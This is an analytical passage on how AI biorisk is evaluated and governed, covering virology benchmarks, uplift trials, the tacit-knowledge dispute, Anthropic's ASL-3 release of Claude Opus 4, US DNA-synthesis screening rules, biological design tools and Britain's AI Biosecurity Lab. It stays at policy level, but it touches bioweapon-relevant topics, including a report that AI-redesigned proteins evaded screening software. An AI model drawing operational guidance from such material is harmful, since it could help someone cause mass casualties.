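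Delivery also receives little attention. Most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Jasper Götting, VCT's lead author, told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapons is less well understood. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said the cult had not worked out where and how to release it. A model that knew no virology might still help someone plan a release. Some studies with people, including RAND's and Amazon's, do assess this kind of planning.

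The sarin attack used a chemical weapon and killed more people than the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five and remain the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern US history. Yet WMDP has about three biology questions for every chemistry question, and VCT and LAB-Bench are biology tests. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues give a good reason to put biology first in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They argue that testers should start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because toxins and pathogens that do not spread from person to person can do only limited damage. This justifies spending more on biology, but it doesn't make the few chemistry tests more informative.

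Question sets also reveal little about how much AI would help experts. VCT compares the model with virologists, but it does not measure how much better a virologist would do with the model's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI may let experts cause even more destruction than they could before. But American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and biological attacks are still extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. The rarity of attacks is reassuring about experts, but it also suggests that lack of skill is not the only thing preventing attacks.

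Another gap concerns biological design tools, specialised models that can, for example, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Pannu and colleagues found that the few published biosecurity studies mainly assessed language models. They knew of no published outside assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether seven language models, acting as agents, can use such tools on a person's behalf. When a question described a function, such as designing a protein, many of the models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time. All seven did worse when the question described a research project and they had to work out which function it needed. In a second experiment, the agents tried to run two tools on tasks that included redesigning a harmless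 fluorescent protein. They showed some ability, but most were inconsistent, and they often failed because they mishandled data or lost track of the task while working alone.

Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, and many of their failures had more to do with operating software than with biology. A test of biological knowledge would therefore probably be a poor measure of how well a model runs these tools. SecureBio's agent tests cover some of the same skills, but Lee and colleagues say few benchmarks do.

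Automated laboratories let a model do more without a skilled person at the bench. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2026 project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The saving came from running experiments and learning from the results, which a model cannot do when it only answers written questions.

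### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics object that most of the work would remain even if an AI gave perfect advice. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning but argues that most later steps are physical and depend on equipment, perishable materials and unwritten skill. A clandestine group also cannot call a technician when a machine breaks or ask a colleague why an experiment looks wrong.

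Olvera's central argument is about probability. If a project has n steps and each must succeed, the chance of completing it is

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

where p1 is the chance of completing the first step, p2 the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on. In Olvera's example, seven steps with a 50% chance each give a total of 0.8%. Suppose that AI raised two of them to 90%. The total would then be about 2.5%, three times as high but still low. A test that covered only those two steps would make the model look far more helpful than it was.

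The result depends heavily on whether the person can retry a failed step. With two tries at each step, and the same chance each time, they would have a 75% chance of completing each step and about a 13% chance of completing the whole project. Olvera stresses that repeated work brings delay and a risk of exposure, so an attacker might not get many second attempts. The steps are also not independent, because a capable person is likely to do well at several. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial would predict that two or three of the 153 participants finished all of them, but nine did. Having to complete every step is still a real obstacle, though a smaller one than multiplying average success rates suggests.

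SecureBio replies that the sceptics lump easy skills together with hard ones. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) arranges laboratory know-how by how long it takes to acquire.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
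| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

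The numbers of graduates and competitors show that basic skills are common, but they are weaker evidence that a person could learn those skills alone, because students have teachers, equipment and time. In Active Site's trial, many novices managed cell culture but very few finished the whole sequence. This result fits both Jia and colleagues' view that some bench skills are quick to learn and Olvera's view that completing one step is far from completing the project.

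They still disagree about whether causing serious harm requires the skills at the bottom of the table. Nobody can settle this in public, because that would require describing the easiest route in detail. Ho and Berg take a middle position. In their reading, expert virologists consider physical skill important, but not substantially more important than other obstacles.

VCT's usefulness depends on what the main barrier is. Its troubleshooting questions mostly cover recognising and diagnosing failures, which a written test can at least partly assess. A high score is worrying if the main barrier is judgement, but no set of questions would detect a barrier of manual skill, equipment or materials. SecureBio, which built VCT, benefits if people accept that judgement matters most.

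### Uplift thresholds and the decision on Claude Opus 4

Company safety policies do not define danger as a test score. Anthropic's policy defines its threshold as uplift, meaning significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and this covers help with obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as knowledge. As written, Anthropic's policy did not adopt the question-answering picture.

The ten biological tests of Claude Opus 4 measured less than the threshold covers, since even the uplift trial ended with written plans. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in the model's system card, which Ho and Berg quote. The company was "not sure" how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

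In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections that its policy attaches to this threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that ASL-3 is meant to address, because the model's knowledge and capabilities in this area had kept improving.

The decision depended on where Anthropic placed the burden of proof. Anthropic required evidence that a model was safe, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the protections, and it did not have to believe that a good score on a virology test meant a novice could succeed in a laboratory. If it had required proof of danger before adding safeguards, the same ten tests would probably have led to no change, since none of them proved that an amateur could make a weapon.

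Benchmarks contributed to the decision mainly because, by the time of Opus 4, the best models scored too high on all three published sets for the results to offer much reassurance. Claude 3 Opus, released the year before, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk. Lee and colleagues write that performance on such evaluations led to higher safety-level protections. That is fair as a summary, but Anthropic did not single out any of the ten tests in its stated reason, and those tests included the trial and the red-teaming. The published evidence does not show that benchmarks determined the decision.

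Ho and Berg considered Anthropic largely justified, although they did not think the tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs. The tests did show that the risk was plausible. Active Site's later null result does not prove Ho and Berg wrong, because the trial could have missed an important effect and Anthropic had acted on uncertainty.

A rule like this is easier to trigger than to reverse. Once models score above experts on the available question sets, another high score cannot show that the precaution was unnecessary. A developer that wanted to lift the protections would need stronger evidence, such as several large laboratory trials showing little or no effect. Saturated benchmarks could therefore increase demand for trials, at least from companies that find the safeguards burdensome.

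### What public rules require of testing

The US government was already concerned about novices before the first of the three question sets existed. In October 2023, five months before WMDP came out, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Pannu and colleagues quote the order's warning about models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. WMDP therefore cannot be the source of this concern. The order could instead have influenced WMDP, since it also directed federal agencies to create "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations", which describes a benchmark better than an eight-week trial.

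The executive order also covered models other than chatbots. It required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations, a threshold some genomic models have since passed. A national security memorandum in October 2024 directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of whether AI could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order, which ended the reporting requirement.

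The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, includes question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies among its examples of model evaluation. It also calls for open-ended testing, so a developer could hardly satisfy it with multiple-choice questions alone. According to Pannu and colleagues, the AI Act itself leaves out models used exclusively for scientific research, a gap that matters for design tools.

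Two American state laws let developers choose how to assess risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, but does not prescribe a type of test. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on developers' published safety plans.

None of these three texts makes question sets compulsory, so none could lock them in the way Britain's wagon rules locked in small coal wagons. But developers remain free to choose the cheapest acceptable test, and a benchmark score is easy to publish. Whether the rules end up favouring benchmarks will depend on what regulators accept as sufficient. Official guidance covers benchmarks better than trials, which could lead regulators to favour benchmarks.

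### Rules on ordering synthetic DNA

Controls on synthetic DNA are the clearest example of policy that does not depend on what a chatbot can answer. A digital design for a pathogen is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, and one way to do that is to order custom DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a design tool or doctoral training.

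Screening is also older than the concern about chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private groups began working on safeguards after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and had developed screening software for voluntary use by the middle of that decade. The government linked screening to AI in 2023, when official guidance on an executive order presented it as a way to manage risks that AI might make worse (quoted in Science|Business, *US launches new controls to guard against AI*). Under the framework that followed in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from compliant suppliers, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

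Its replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA strand), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who violate it can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

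NIST will test the screening systems by trying to defeat them, so the government will no longer rely on suppliers' assurances. Most of the published evidence on AI models still comes from their developers.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the rules with reservations, according to a *Science* report relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT classroom exercise with chatbots, thought the policy would make misuse harder. He regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers and considered parts of it vague, including the rule on short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may take back but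 are not required to, and about ways of altering organisms without synthetic DNA.

Closing the largest gap would take legislation. NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip it. Bills in both houses of Congress address the problem. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening.

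Executives whose companies publish benchmark scores were therefore asking for a control that does not depend on those scores. ChinaTalk also notes that the burden of this control falls mainly on DNA suppliers, not AI developers, so the executives were asking for little from their own companies. Their support is still evidence that the leading companies do not think the danger lies only in what their models will answer.

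Opinions differ on how much American rules can influence foreign DNA suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and warns that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries. Both effects are likely, because access to the US market gives suppliers a reason to comply only if they depend on American customers.

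### Design tools

Policy on design tools is less developed. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Many come from universities, and according to Transformer most are open-source and have no safeguards. The tools are becoming more capable. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could help treat disease.

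A July 2026 US policy on high-risk biological research places few restrictions on purely computational work. Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the restrictions apply if the work results in a biological agent of the prohibited kind. Research that stays on a computer is permitted unless it involves what the government calls an entity of concern. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but officials have not yet imposed much on the people who build the tools. Before the policy, more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed voluntary commitments to evaluate their systems before release.

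So far the more concrete response has been in how DNA suppliers screen orders. In October 2025 researchers reported that some proteins redesigned with AI could get past the screening software. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The problem involved an AI design tool, and fixing it improved a physical safeguard without relying on any chatbot's virology score.

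Question sets probably don't explain why the rules on biological design tools are thin. The government had a reporting threshold for biological models before WMDP existed, and lost it when a new president revoked the executive order that contained it. Design tools are also hard to test. Pannu and colleagues note that the field has no common approach, and recommend testing for dangerous capabilities instead of working from lists of pathogens, which can give a false sense of security. A similar criticism applies to any fixed question set.

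### The British laboratory

Britain has put public money into detecting and responding to disease outbreaks as well as into testing AI models. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. Both would be useful against a natural outbreak or an attack planned without AI.

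OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million more, but mostly as computing, model credits, access and technical support. The headline total of £300 million therefore overstates the cash available, and the value of the credits depends on prices the companies set. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a second objective, preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government's announcement includes prevention in the laboratory's mission, but not in its initial work.

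The wider package gives a rough idea of the government's priorities. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Including the £100 million for the lab, biosecurity gets £165 million, compared with £120 million for testing and research on all the risks the institute studies, of which biology is only one. This split makes it unlikely that the government saw the danger as a matter of questions and answers.

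### Cited, influential or limiting

Three claims about benchmarks and policy are easy to confuse: that people cite benchmarks, that benchmarks affect decisions, and that they limit which risks policy addresses.

Citations of benchmarks are easy to document. Scores appear throughout developers' system cards, and Lee and colleagues begin their case for concern by noting that leading models now match or outperform experts in areas such as virology troubleshooting. But someone can cite a score to illustrate a view they already hold, so these citations don't establish that benchmarks shaped views of the risk.

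There is good evidence that benchmarks influenced some company decisions. High scores removed one of the grounds on which Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 without stricter protections, and in 2026 the company released Claude Opus 5 after automated tests alone. The evidence that benchmarks influenced governments is much weaker. The Cabinet Office's announcement refers to increasingly capable AI systems but mentions no test result, and DNA screening had been a policy concern for two decades. Benchmarks may have added to the general alarm that contributed to such measures, particularly once models outscored virologists, but that alarm is hard to trace to any one test.

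The evidence for the third claim comes only from risk assessments. The clearest case is still Shanghai AI Lab's decision to leave out risks that had no standard benchmark. Developers' reports on language models also cover knowledge in much more detail than delivery, equipment or chemistry. Government policy as a whole is broader and includes rules on DNA orders and spending on vaccines. Parts of it are narrow, such as its attention to novices and its light treatment of design tools, but that narrowness either predates the question sets or has a better explanation.

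Rules about AI models are more likely to narrow than the rest of biosecurity policy, because they depend on tests of those models. If a regulator reviewing a safety plan under the European code or the state laws treated benchmark scores as a complete assessment, developers would have little reason to study what the questions omit. Records of those reviews would show whether this happens, especially in cases where a developer offered only scores and the regulator asked for a trial or a test of delivery planning.
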